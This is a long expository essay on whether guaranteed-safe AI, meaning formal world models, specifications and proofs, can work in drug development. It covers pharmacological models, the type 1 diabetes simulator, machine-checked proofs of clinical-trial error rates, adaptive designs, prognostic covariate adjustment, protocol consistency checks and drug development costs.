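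The same kind of model is much more accurate once researchers have given the drug to people. Wagner, Pan and colleagues (2015) reviewed models that companies had sent to the FDA. The models predicted how much one drug would raise the level of another by blocking the enzymes that break it down. About four-fifths of the predicted changes in total exposure were within a factor of 1.25 of the measured change. The companies had typically adjusted these models to fit earlier human data on the same drug. The same equations can therefore be accurate enough for some decisions about a familiar drug but unreliable for a drug that nobody has taken.

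Knowing where the drug goes doesn't establish what it will do. Quantitative systems pharmacology tries to model the remaining steps, from the drug's molecular target through the cells and organs to the patient's symptoms. With Pfizer's painkiller PF-04457845, the early steps went as expected, but the assumed connection to pain was wrong. The drug blocks an enzyme that destroys some of the body's own pain-relieving molecules. Huggins and colleagues (2012) tested it in patients with arthritis of the knee and found that it blocked more than 96% of the enzyme's activity and raised the levels of those molecules. It relieved pain no better than a placebo, although naproxen, an ordinary painkiller, worked in the same trial.

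Developers of these models have no standard test comparable to the one for drug concentrations, partly because each model covers a different disease. Even repeating published calculations can be difficult. Kirouac, Cicali and Schmidt (2019) examined 18 models from a leading journal in the field and could regenerate the published figures directly from the supplied code for only four. Guaranteed-safe AI could help because it requires an explicit, machine-readable model, but a model that runs correctly may still describe the disease poorly.

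AI researchers hope to learn biology from data instead of writing out each mechanism. A "virtual cell" is a model trained to predict how a cell will respond to a change, such as switching a gene on. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep-learning models of this kind. In one test, the models had to predict how human leukaemia cells would respond when scientists activated two genes together. None of the models did better than a deliberately crude method that added up the effects of activating each gene alone. The task was much easier than predicting a patient's response, because the cells were nearly identical and grew in a dish.

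A patient's "digital twin" is a forecast of how that patient's disease would develop, usually without the new treatment. Wang, Florian and colleagues (2025) generated twins for participants in an Alzheimer's trial from measurements taken at the start. After 96 weeks, the correlation between the forecast and actual changes was between 0.30 and 0.39, depending on the measurement. Squaring those correlations gives the share of the differences between patients that the twins accounted for, about 9% to 15%. Forecasts this accurate can make a trial somewhat smaller, but they are far from accurate enough to guarantee what will happen to any one patient. AI has advanced quickly since then, so the best current models may do better.

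### The exception: simulated patients with type 1 diabetes

The best counterexample to the critics' claim is a type 1 diabetes simulator built by the Universities of Virginia and Padova. In January 2008 the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal tests of automatic insulin controllers.

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they must inject or pump it. Too little insulin damages the body over the years and can cause a dangerous build-up of acid within hours or days, while too much can cause unconsciousness or death. An automatic controller reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the pump. A faulty controller could kill someone overnight, so developers needed evidence of safety before they tried one on people.

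The simulator tracks glucose and insulin as they move between the gut, liver, blood and other tissues. Its equation for glucose in the blood, G_p, is

dG_p/dt = EGP + Ra − U − E − k₁G_p + k₂G_t

EGP is the glucose the liver releases, and Ra is the glucose arriving from a meal. U is the amount that the brain and some other tissues use regardless of insulin, and E is the amount lost in urine. The last two terms describe exchange with glucose in the remaining tissues, G_t. Other equations describe how injected insulin reaches the blood, reduces the liver's output and makes muscle take up more glucose.

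The Padova researchers based the model on an experiment in which 204 healthy people ate a meal containing chemically labelled glucose while receiving other labelled glucose through a vein. The labels let researchers tell the meal's glucose apart from glucose made by the liver, which an ordinary blood test can't do. The team then adapted the model to type 1 diabetes and created 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children). These patients differ in how strongly they respond to insulin, among other things, so a controller has to work for a range of people instead of one average patient.

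Developers could now quickly test a controller on the whole virtual population, and human trials followed within months of the FDA's decision. In 2019, Brown and colleagues reported a six-month trial of a controller derived from the Virginia group's work, with 168 participants. Those who used it had their glucose in the target range 71% of the time, up from 61%, while the control group stayed at 59%. Nobody in either group had an episode of severe low blood sugar.

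Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2017) produced a small example of guaranteed-safe control of human physiology, with the world model, specification and proof that supporters want. They combined a simplified version of the Padova equations with a basic controller that switches between preset insulin rates. They then calculated an envelope containing every glucose level the model could reach from a range of starting conditions, and used it to verify that glucose would stay within safe limits overnight.

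So some models of the body are good enough, but diabetes is an unusually favourable case. Doctors have used insulin for a century, the main outcome, blood glucose, is a single number that a sensor can measure every few minutes, and the controller can correct dosing errors the same day. Researchers could also feed people, give them insulin and measure what happened. Developers of a drug with a new target have none of these advantages at the start.

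Later data showed that the simulator's 2008 version didn't describe low blood sugar well enough, even though accuracy mattered most there. No proof based on the 2008 equations could have revealed this problem. The 2013 version added glucagon, the hormone that raises blood sugar when it falls too far, and changed how insulin acts at low glucose levels. Visentin and colleagues (2014) then compared the new version with 96 glucose records taken after meals from 24 patients, and found a good match.

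The FDA also let the simulator replace only the animal tests that come before the first human studies, and those studies still had to show that the controllers were safe. In Brown's trial, one participant using the controller developed diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, after the tube that delivers insulin failed. A model of glucose and insulin can't predict this unless it also models tube failures.

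### Widening the model until it contains the truth

Ammann's main reply is that a world model can be true without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Modellers who are unsure about a patient can therefore use a wider family of models. Ammann cites a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot whose designers couldn't model the soft rubber on the bat exactly. They represented it with three extra springs, and the robot could beat most people. Ammann acknowledges that this approximation had no certified limit on its error. The designers could test whether it was good enough by letting the robot play, since a missed shot hurts nobody.

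A wider family of models rules out more designs. Suppose a drug works only if a patient's exposure is at least 10 units and is toxic above 40. The company knows the dose, but knows only to within a factor of f in either direction how quickly patients clear the drug. Exposure is proportional to the dose divided by the clearance, so the highest possible exposure is f² times the lowest. A dose that is certain to be both safe and effective exists only if f² is at most 4, so f can be at most 2.

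Modellers commonly count a clearance prediction as a success if it is within a factor of two of the observed value, and an error of that size uses up the whole margin in this example. If the uncertainty is a factor of 3, the company can still guarantee safety by lowering the dose until the worst case is 40 units. But some patients might then receive only 4.4 units, less than half of what they need. The safety specification does not rule this out, since even a dose of zero would satisfy it for every model in the family.

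Patients' behaviour causes the same problem. A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could build such a cautious model of human psychology, and how much valuable work would remain possible under it. Suppose 20% of the patients in each group of a trial drop out and their outcomes are unknown. Among the rest, 60% improve on the drug and 40% on the placebo. If the model assumes nothing about the missing patients, the drug's true advantage could be anywhere from minus 4 to 36 percentage points. Statisticians narrow the range by assuming that dropouts resemble the patients who stayed, at least after adjusting for known differences, but that assumption could be wrong.

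Ammann suggests that scientists could guarantee a virus can't infect people without simulating a whole body, by checking that none of its proteins would help it enter a human cell. Ammann notes that this cautious test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells to work. A laboratory screening orders for dangerous DNA might accept that loss, but a company developing a gene therapy could not.

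Widening the ranges of a model's parameters doesn't help if a whole mechanism is missing. In 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates immune cells, at a dose 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in monkeys. All six suffered organ failure but survived. Scientists later found that some of the immune cells involved carry the antibody's target in humans but not in the monkeys used. A model based on the monkey results would have been wrong about the safe dose even with a safety margin of 100. However, investigators calculated that the dose would have immediately occupied most of the available targets in the men's bodies. A simple model of binding, used cautiously, would have led to a much lower first dose, and European regulators later recommended this kind of calculation. So rough models can prevent disasters if someone chooses the right mechanism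 to be cautious about.

Ammann's second line of defence is to monitor the patient and switch to a safer policy if the measurements disagree with the model. This suits insulin controllers, which get new readings every few minutes. It works less well if the harm appears late or can't be reversed. In the TGN1412 trial, staff started the men's infusions about ten minutes apart. The first serious symptoms took roughly an hour to appear, and by then all six men had received the drug.

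Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper that named the approach, replied to the critics that engineers already handle a complicated world with simplified models, and that physicists know the fundamental laws governing everyday matter. Proofs can use those laws without simulating everything. For example, conservation of energy limits how far a spring can ever stretch. A similar law in pharmacology is that the body can't contain more of a drug than the patient has received. If a doctor injects 100 milligrams into a patient with 3 litres of blood plasma, the average concentration in the plasma can never exceed about 33 milligrams per litre. This limit is completely reliable, but no one can work out from it whether 33 milligrams per litre is dangerous.

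Omohundro also thinks critics misread an earlier proposal, written with the physicist Max Tegmark, for safe DNA-making machines. Hatfield-Dodds understood it as requiring a proof that each DNA sequence is harmless to people, and said this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro says a safety board would choose the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make any others. A hospital could similarly prove that an AI system never exceeds the doses its doctors allow, but the reason to believe those doses are safe would be the doctors' judgement, not the proof.

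### Whether AI will supply better models

Supporters also expect AI to improve the models themselves. Ammann proposes AI assistants that would help scientists write formal models, suggest corrections and search for cases the scientists had overlooked. Other systems could extract possible mechanisms from the scientific literature. Dickson doubted this in 2024, predicting that AI would help much more with proofs than with models. Dickson argued that experts had already spent millions of hours modelling biology, so even AI systems as good as those experts might not transform the work.

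The cost of finding a certificate is a much weaker objection than it was. Ammann reported in a 2025 reply that AI systems' success rate on a standard set of mathematics problems had risen from 26% to 63% in a year, and machine-checked proofs became far cheaper in 2026. Ammann acknowledged in a May 2026 plan that, as proofs scale up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully. Auditors can check a model against the published biology, but they can't easily tell whether that biology is right.

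The evidence that AI has improved predictions about patients is weaker. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compared AI-assisted drug programmes at small companies with similar programmes that didn't use AI. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-assisted programmes succeeded in phase 1, a substantially higher share than in the comparison group. In phase 2, they did no better. Too few had completed phase 3 for a useful comparison.

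This pattern fits how the companies used AI. Most had used it to design molecules against known targets, which could make a drug safer or easier to absorb without improving anyone's understanding of the disease. The group was small, though, and success rates across the industry hadn't changed from the year before. These programmes also began years earlier, with much less capable AI, so their results can't show what the systems of late 2026 could do.

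Better AI could find patterns in existing data that people have missed and choose more informative experiments. It could also quickly write many rival models of a disease, making it less likely that all of them are wrong. But some of the necessary data don't exist yet. If nobody has taken a drug for two years, its effects after two years can only be estimated from related drugs or from theory. Better AI can make those estimates more accurate, but patients still have to take the drug for that long before anyone can check them.

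### Designs that don't depend on a forecast

The most effective reply to the critics is that a trial designer doesn't have to know whether the drug works, because the design has to perform well either way.

In a hypothetical trial of 200 patients, a rule lets researchers stop halfway if the drug looks useless. The rule stops 60% of trials of ineffective drugs and 5% of trials of effective ones. If 28% of the drugs tested this way are effective, the rule spares an average of about 45 patients per trial. If half are effective, it spares about 33. Whatever the share, the average saving is between 5 and 60 patients, and the rule stops no more than 5% of trials of effective drugs. An AI system could search for rules that do well across this whole range, and proving that they do would require no model of the disease.

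Some guarantees about harm also require little knowledge of physiology. Suppose researchers will stop giving the drug as soon as two patients develop a serious liver injury. The number of further injuries then depends mainly on how many people have already taken the drug when researchers detect the second injury. If ten patients start treatment each month and the injury takes three months to appear, about 30 more people will have been exposed. The designer needs a reliable upper limit on the delay, but doesn't need to know how the drug damages the liver.

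That limit may come from experience with similar drugs, and if it is uncertain, the protocol can slow recruitment. But a cancer that appears ten years after treatment comes too late for any stopping rule. A guarantee against such a cancer would have to rest on a model of how the drug could cause it, or on evidence that the drug doesn't.

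## A middle position: prove things about the trial, not about the patient

Statisticians can prove that a trial is unlikely to mislead people even if nobody can predict what the drug will do. They did this for decades before anyone proposed guaranteed-safe AI, and their proofs have much the same parts. The world model describes how researchers recruit patients, assign them to groups and record their outcomes. The safety specification limits the type I error rate, and the certificate is a calculation showing that the limit holds. There is still a gap between the model and the real trial, but it mostly concerns recruitment and record-keeping, which people can inspect and partly control.

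The guarantee is also narrower than the one Dalrymple wanted. A limit on type I errors protects future patients from useless drugs, while Dalrymple's sample specification covers harm to anyone, including the people in the trial.

### A trial of 25 patients

Suppose researchers give a new cancer drug to 25 patients, without a control group. Existing treatments shrink tumours in about 20% of similar patients. Under the protocol, the researchers will declare success if at least 9 of the 25 respond. If each patient responds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of success is

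P(at least 9 respond) = Σ C(25, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 9 to k = 25

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k patients out of 25.

| True response rate | Chance that the trial declares success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05% |
| 15% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 4.7% |
| 25% | 15% |
| 30% | 32% |
| 40% | 73% |
| 50% | 95% |

A drug with a response rate of 20% or less is no improvement, so the first three rows show type I error rates. They don't cover the rates in between, such as 17.3%. To cover every rate, we can model each patient as drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and responding if it is below the response rate p. Raising p can add responders but never remove any, so the chance of 9 or more responses can't fall as p rises. The 4.7% at a response rate of 20% is therefore an upper limit for all lower rates, and calculating it doesn't require knowing how the drug works. The power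 of 73%, however, applies only if the true rate is 40%, which somebody has to guess.

The proof still assumes, among other things, that 20% is the right benchmark for these patients. If they are healthier than earlier patients, and 25% of them would have responded to existing treatment, a drug that is no better than existing treatment will pass 15% of the time. A randomised control group removes this problem, because both groups come from the same population.

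Another assumption is that patients respond independently. As an extreme case, suppose five clinics treat five patients each, and within each clinic either everyone responds or nobody does, perhaps because of how the clinic reads its scans. Two clinics with responders are then enough for the trial to succeed, and the type I error rate rises to 26%. The proof also requires the researchers to fix the rule in advance, record outcomes honestly and count every patient.

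Even if all of this holds, a successful trial doesn't establish that the drug works. Suppose 1 in 10 of the drugs tested this way is effective, with a response rate of 40%, and the rest are ineffective, with a rate of 20%. In 1,000 trials, about 73 effective drugs and 42 ineffective ones will pass, so 37% of the drugs that pass are ineffective. If half the drugs tested are effective, that figure falls to 6%. The same proof is valid in both cases, and only knowledge of the drugs and the disease can show which case is more realistic. The proof also can't show that the endpoint matters to patients, since a drug may shrink tumours without helping anyone live longer.

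### Proofs that a computer can check

Software can now produce certificates of this kind. *StatClaim* (Manathunga, 2026) presents a language for describing trial designs and software that translates claims about their error rates and power into Lean, a system in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

Manathunga tested it on 102 designs that Simon published in 1989 for early cancer trials. Each has two stages, so that researchers can stop early if few patients respond. In the first design, they treat 9 patients and stop if none responds. Otherwise they treat 15 more and declare success if at least 3 of the 24 respond. A drug with a response rate of 5% passes 9.3% of the time, within the design's limit of 10%. A drug with a response rate of 25% passes 90.3% of the time. Testing the weaker drug takes 14.5 patients on average.

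Lean confirmed the error and power limits for all 102 designs. Manathunga also recalculated the other figures in the 1989 tables and found four printed probabilities of early stopping that were off by more than half a percentage point. A numerical search supported the claim that the designs are the most efficient possible, but Lean did not prove it.

The software also withholds a certificate if a researcher writes that the trial may stop at some unspecified point depending on the data. The claim about the trial's error rate stays unresolved until the researcher supplies an exact stopping rule.

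For many common analyses, including t-tests and survival comparisons, StatClaim cites the statistical literature instead of providing its own proof. Manathunga encoded part of AstraZeneca's analysis plan for a chronic lung disease trial with 500 patients per group. Lean could check that the whole sequence of tests controlled the error rate only by assuming that the component tests did. The exercise also revealed that neither the plan nor the protocol stated whether higher values of one symptom score were better, although the planned comparison makes sense only if they are.

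Most of these common analyses rely on approximations that become accurate as a trial grows. *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026) presents a Lean library of central results about such approximations, which could help fill the gap. But no extension of the library could show that the recruited patients fit the model, or that the researchers chose the endpoint before they saw the results.

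### Why adaptive trials are harder

Each time researchers look at the data, a useless drug has another chance to look good by luck. Five looks at the 5% level raise the type I error rate to about 14%, and even two, halfway through and at the end, raise it to about 8%. The rate is lower than it would be if the looks were independent (9.75% for two) because each look includes the patients from the one before.

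The simplest fix is to divide the 5% among the looks. With five looks, researchers can test at 1% each time, and the total can't exceed 5%. StatClaim certifies designs of this kind, again assuming that each test is valid. The method is stricter than it needs to be because it ignores the overlap between looks. Accounting for the overlap lets researchers test at about 1.6% each time, which gives the trial more power.

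Some trials also change each new patient's chance of receiving each treatment as results arrive. *A computational method for type I error rate control* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2025) cites one such method that was meant to maximise power. When researchers combined it with a standard test in a simulated trial of 50 people, the type I error rate reached 82.2%. The test relies on an approximation that can fail badly in small trials.

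For two treatments with yes-or-no outcomes, Baas and colleagues avoid the approximation. The probability that the trial ends with a particular set of counts, x, is

P(x) = g(x) · p₁^s₁ (1 − p₁)^f₁ · p₂^s₂ (1 − p₂)^f₂

where s₁ and f₁ are the numbers of successes and failures on the first treatment, p₁ is its true success rate, and s₂, f₂ and p₂ are the same for the second. The factor g(x) adds up all the sequences of assignments and outcomes that lead to those counts, weighted by the assignment rule. If the treatments are equally good, p₁ equals p₂, and among results with the same total number of successes the unknown rate cancels out. Statisticians can then choose a threshold that keeps the type I error rate below 5% whatever the rate is. An efficient algorithm makes this practical for trials of up to 1,000 people, where the limit used to be about 100.

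Kojima, Sunami and Takeda (2026), in *Finite-Boundary Reduction and Exact Verification of Strong Familywise Error*, obtained exact results for trials that compare several doses at once. Their designs drop doses that seem ineffective or too toxic, and apply looser criteria while more doses remain in the trial. The true rates of benefit and toxicity could take infinitely many values. The paper proves that the worst case always occurs when each dose is in one of three extreme states:

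- only just ineffective enough to count as bad, but never toxic
- only just toxic enough to count as bad, but always effective
- always effective and never toxic.

With five doses, that leaves 242 combinations to check, or 20 if the rules treat all doses alike. In the five-dose design tested, the chance of accepting at least one bad dose was highest, at 9.56%, when one dose was perfect and the other four were slightly too toxic. It was at most 9.38% when all five were bad. The chance was higher with one perfect dose because that dose stays in the trial, which loosens the criteria for the others. Checking only the all-bad cases would have missed the maximum, although both figures were below the 10% limit.

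The looser criteria help when several doses are good. When all five were good, the design kept all of them 56% of the time, compared with 18% for a design that judged each dose separately. When only one was good, the design gained little and needed an average of 206 patients instead of 158. The proof doesn't cover trials that use results from one dose to help judge another or let results affect when the analyses take place.

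### Simulation with a guarantee between the points

Many adaptive designs are too complicated for exact calculation, so companies simulate them. They choose some plausible response rates, run thousands of imaginary trials at each, and count how often a useless drug passes. The count at each response rate is subject to chance, and the error rate might be higher somewhere between the chosen response rates.

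Yang, Thompson and Sklar (2022), in *Guarantees for Comprehensive Simulation Assessment of Statistical Methods*, deal with both, improving on a method Michael Sklar proposed earlier. They divide the range of possible response rates into small tiles and simulate the trial repeatedly at the centre of each. From the number of simulated trials that end in an error, they calculate an upper confidence limit on the error rate at the centre. They use an inequality to limit how much higher the error rate could be elsewhere in the tile. This works because a small change in the response rate makes only a small change to the probability of any set of results, however complicated the trial's rules are.

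The inequality is simplest when the trial's result is a single normally distributed number with a standard deviation of 1. If the error rate at the centre is at most a, then at a distance v from the centre it is at most

exp(−½(√(−2 ln a) − v)²)

provided v is no larger than the square root. If a is 2%, the limit is 2.06% at a distance of 0.01, 2.30% at 0.05 and 2.63% at 0.1. Smaller tiles therefore give a tighter guarantee but need more simulations.

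Yang and colleagues tested the method on two designs with four unknown response rates each, using a single Nvidia V100, a graphics chip launched in 2017.

| | Trial of one drug in four patient groups | Trial of three treatments and a control |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 140 | up to 800 |
| Simulated trials | 7.34 trillion | 960 billion |
| Computing time | 4 hours | 5 days |
| Upper limit on the type I error rate | up to 60% | 2.5% |

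The first design uses results from each of the four groups to help estimate the drug's effect in the others. If the drug fails in every group, the type I error rate is low. But if it works very well in one group, that group's results raise the estimates for the others, and the trial may declare success in groups where the drug does nothing. Nobody had adjusted this design to control the error rate in such cases, so the limit of 60% isn't evidence against the method.

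An FDA official suggested the second design, which can drop treatments early and take the best one into a larger stage. The team used the simulations to set the threshold for success so that the error rate, averaged over the thresholds the procedure might produce, would be at most 2.5%. Covering the whole range with the smallest tiles would have taken 281 trillion tiles, but the team needed only 38.6 million because it used small ones only where the error rate was high. Allowing for chance and for the gaps between points used up only about 0.2 percentage points of the 2.5%, so the guarantee reduced power only slightly.

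The guarantee covers response rates between about 27% and 73%. If one treatment's response rate is far below that range, the error rate can rise to about 3.1%. The number of simulations needed grows quickly with the number of unknown rates. The published examples cover only yes-or-no and normally distributed outcomes, and somebody also has to justify the assumed type of outcome.

The method is attractive for guaranteed-safe AI because it tests the trial's actual computer code without anyone having to understand it. Yang and colleagues suggest, speculatively, that a neural network could decide when to stop a trial or which treatment the next patient gets. AI could also propose thousands of designs, and a company could discard any that failed the check. *Rapid evaluation and calibration of Bayesian group sequential designs via conjugate-mixture semi-simulation* (2026) offers a fast way to screen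 designs first. It evaluated 438 designs with up to ten looks at the data in about four minutes per hypothesis. These are estimates for particular hypotheses, so the chosen design would still need a rigorous check over the whole range.

### When AI analyses the data

An AI system might also analyse the results, and its developers may keep changing it. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) cites a case in which replacing one Claude model with another raised an AI analyst's type I error rate on one benchmark from 8.2% to 78%, against a target of 10%.

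Their solution is to freeze each new version and test it on freshly simulated studies in which any positive finding would be a mistake. For an overall error rate of 5%, a version goes into use only if the upper confidence limit on its own error rate is at most 4.52% in every simulated scenario. If the test stayed the same, a bad version would eventually pass by luck after enough updates, so the test becomes stricter each time. Update r may use only a fraction 6/(π²r²) of the total 0.5% allowance for passing a bad version, which is 61% of it for the first update, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. These fractions never add up to more than 1, so the chance of ever using a bad version stays below 0.5%, however many updates there are.

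Sun and colleagues tried this on an AI system that judges whether a drug product delivers its active ingredient to the body the same way as a reference product. The system's error rate reached 9.8% without the checks but never exceeded 4.5% with them, and it kept 82% of the power that the best valid updates would have given. This is close to what ARIA wanted from AI with quantitative guarantees, and it requires no model of how a drug cures a disease. But the guarantee applies only to studies that resemble one of the simulated scenarios, which specify details such as the number of volunteers, how much they vary and how many drop out.

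### Using a forecast without having to trust it

Unlearn, a company that sells AI forecasts of patients' outcomes, developed a method called PROCOVA, short for prognostic covariate adjustment. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) endorsed it for phase 2 and 3 trials whose outcome is a continuous measurement. (EMA is the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator.)

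The method has three steps. First, developers train a model on past patients to predict how each new patient would do on the control treatment. That prediction is the patient's prognostic score. Next, statisticians take the score's expected accuracy into account when they choose the sample size. After the trial, they estimate the drug's effect with the equation

outcome = b₀ + b₁ × treatment + b₂ × score + error

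where treatment is 1 for patients on the drug and 0 for the control group, so b₁ is the estimated effect. If patients with high scores tend to do well anyway, the equation removes that source of variation and the drug's effect is easier to see.

The score uses only information from before the random assignment, so the two groups have the same scores on average, however bad the model is. If the scores are pure noise, b₂ will be close to zero and the analysis will be almost the same as without them. EMA concluded that, in a large enough trial, the model's performance does not affect the type I error rate or the accuracy of the confidence intervals. According to *On the uncertainty from the first-stage estimation of prognostic covariate adjustment* (2026), the estimated effect approaches the true average effect as the trial grows, even if both the score and the equation are wrong.

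Compared with making no adjustment, adjusting for the score reduces the sample size needed for a given power by a fraction r², where r is the score's correlation with the actual outcome. The Alzheimer's digital twins described earlier would reduce the number of patients needed by about 9% to 15%, even though they predict individual outcomes poorly. The gain over ordinary practice is smaller, because statisticians often already adjust for simple measurements such as age or disease severity.

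A bad model can still reduce a trial's power if the company has relied on it to make the trial smaller. The blood pressure trial in the first section needed 142 patients per group for 80% power. A company that expected a correlation of 0.5 could cut the groups to 107 patients each. If the score turned out to be worthless, power would fall to about 68%, and the company would be more likely to miss an effective drug. The type I error rate would stay at 5%, so the risk of selling a useless drug would not rise. EMA therefore advises companies to test the model on separate data and to assume that it will do somewhat worse in the new trial.

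Unlearn's *Not every use of AI in trial analysis carries the same risk* (2026) makes a similar distinction. The company regards adding the score to a full-sized trial as low risk, and using it to justify a smaller trial as riskier. Replacing the control group with predictions carries a different kind of risk, because without random assignment an error in the model directly biases the estimated effect.

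The protection doesn't automatically extend to every kind of outcome. *Improving Power in Randomized Controlled Trials with Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2026) warns that simply adding the score to the Cox model, the standard way to analyse survival times, removes the protection, and proposes a different adjustment that restores it.

Regulators haven't been enthusiastic about PROCOVA, despite its statistical validity. At a meeting in May 2026, statisticians from European regulators reported few submissions that used prognostic scores like PROCOVA's, according to minutes from EFSPI (2026), the European federation of drug industry statisticians. They disliked scores that nobody can interpret, and some doubted that companies should cut sample sizes at all, since trials also need enough patients to reveal side effects and differences between subgroups. The industry statisticians asked why a score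 needs to be interpretable if its only purpose is to improve precision. The guarantee doesn't depend on understanding the score, so the question is reasonable, but a smaller trial would still provide less evidence about safety.

### Checking the protocol for contradictions

Some mistakes in a protocol are purely logical. Suppose three eligibility rules, pages apart, require that a patient was diagnosed within the past 26 weeks, has since had at least 24 weeks of standard treatment, and has had no treatment for the past 4 weeks. The last two rules together require at least 28 weeks since diagnosis, so nobody can qualify, even though each rule sounds reasonable on its own. A visit schedule can contain the same kind of mistake. If a scan is due no earlier than day 22 and a biopsy at least 7 days after the scan, the biopsy can't happen before day 29. No patient can then follow the schedule if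 the next dose must come after the biopsy but no later than day 28.

A program called a constraint solver can find such contradictions and prove that no solution exists, once the rules are translated into logic. AI systems already do this translation to match patients with trials. *SatIR* (2026) turns eligibility rules into constraints and keeps the original sentence beside each one, so a reader can compare them. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a solver decides whether a patient is eligible, then lists the assumptions it made about missing information and the facts that would reverse the decision if they changed. A solver given only a trial's own rules could check whether any patient could satisfy them. Its answer would be reliable only if the translation was accurate, so a person would still have to compare the translation with the original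 rules.

Researchers can also prove that a protocol's instructions always lead to an acceptable next step. *An Executable Specification of Oncology Dose-Escalation Protocols with Prolog* (Norris and Triska, 2024) presents the common "3+3" protocol as a computer program. In the protocol's usual form, doctors give a dose to three patients and move to a higher one if none has a severe side effect. If one does, they treat three more at the same dose, and move up only if none of those is affected. Before the trial begins, researchers can use the program to prove safety properties. They might prove, for example, that the protocol never raises the dose after two severe reactions at the current level. The program can then advise doctors during the trial.

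Such a proof shows what the doctors will do, not that the dose is safe. Even if a dose severely harms 40% of patients, there is a 31% chance that the first three to six will have few enough reactions for the doctors to move to a higher dose.

Checks like these would be easier if all protocols had the same structure. ICH's *Clinical Electronic Structured Harmonised Protocol (CeSHarP)* (2025), known as M11, is an international standard for that structure. ICH is a council in which regulators and drug companies agree on common technical requirements, and its regulatory members adopted M11 in November 2025. The US version, the FDA's *M11 Clinical Electronic Structured Harmonised Protocol (CeSHarP)* (2026), followed in May 2026. The standard consists of a guideline, a template and a technical specification for exchanging protocols electronically. EMA slides list less ambiguity, shared terminology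 and advanced uses of AI among the expected benefits. With M11, software can find the eligibility rules and visit times in predictable places, but it still has to interpret each rule.

Logical consistency is also a very low standard for a protocol. Advarra's *Operationalizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Clinical Research* (2026) describes AI tools that compare a draft with past protocols and flag eligibility rules that few patients meet or schedules with unusually many visits. Advarra, which sells services to clinical trials, presents these flags as advice based on past patterns, without proof. They address problems that a solver can't detect. If a hospital sees 500 patients a year with the disease, 2% of them meet every rule and half of those agree to take part, it will enrol five a year. A solver would still find the rules consistent, because that requires only one possible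 patient who meets them all.

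## How much of the cost of drug development better designs could save

The commercial case for guaranteed-safe AI depends on three amounts: what companies spend, how much of it a better trial design or production process could save, and how much of that saving companies would get only if the AI came with a proof. Published research gives a rough estimate of the first and a partial estimate of the second, but nobody has measured the third.

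### What a new drug costs

DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, produced the best-known high estimate of the cost of developing a drug. According to *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, they used confidential data on 106 products from 10 large companies. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) used public company accounts and found usable figures for 63 of the 355 drugs the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018. Most of the 63 came from small and medium-sized companies.

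Three newer estimates use other methods. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) combines public and proprietary data for 2000 to 2018. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues at the research institute RAND, 2025) studies 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* (the consultancy Deloitte, 2026) covers 20 of the companies that spend most on research. All the figures below are averages per drug.

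| Estimate | Drug's own direct cost | With failed drugs | With failed drugs and cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues | – | $1.5bn | $2.8bn |
| Wouters and colleagues | $374m | – | $1.6bn |
| Sertkaya and colleagues | $173m | $516m | $879m |
| Mulcahy and colleagues | $369m | – | $1.31bn |
| Deloitte | – | $2.67bn | – |

The figures for DiMasi and Wouters come from *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals*, which adjusts both to 2018 prices. Wouters and colleagues originally published a lower average of $1.34 billion, which some papers still cite.

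Much of the variation comes from what the estimates include, such as spending on failed drugs and the cost of capital. If one drug in five succeeds and each costs $100 million to test, the company spends $500 million per success. The cost of capital is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. A sum of $100 million spent eight years before approval counts as $222 million at the 10.5% a year that DiMasi and Wouters used, and as $186 million at the 8.1% that Mulcahy and colleagues chose.

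Cost estimates also depend on which companies and drugs are included. Large companies may run more expensive trials, and a study of cancer medicines cited in *R&D Costs of New Medicines* found that drugs a company develops itself can cost more than those it acquires. A few very expensive drugs also raise the averages. In the RAND study, the median was $708 million, and leaving out two of the 38 drugs cut the average from $1.31 billion to $950 million.

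Deloitte's figure depends partly on how many drugs are in late development. The figure rose by 20% in 2025, when 17 of the 20 companies increased their research spending and the number of late-stage drugs fell by 4.6%. That fall would raise the average by about 5% even if no trial had become more expensive.

These totals are a poor starting point for estimating savings from better trials because they include laboratory research, and the larger ones also include a return to investors, which is not an out-of-pocket expense. Yearly spending on trials is more useful because it covers trials of drugs that fail, which also need good designs.

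### What a better protocol could save

A single trial costs far less than developing a drug. Moore, Zhang and colleagues (2018) estimated a median cost of $19 million for the main trials behind 59 FDA approvals. A 2020 follow-up, which covered more trials, had a median estimate of $48 million.

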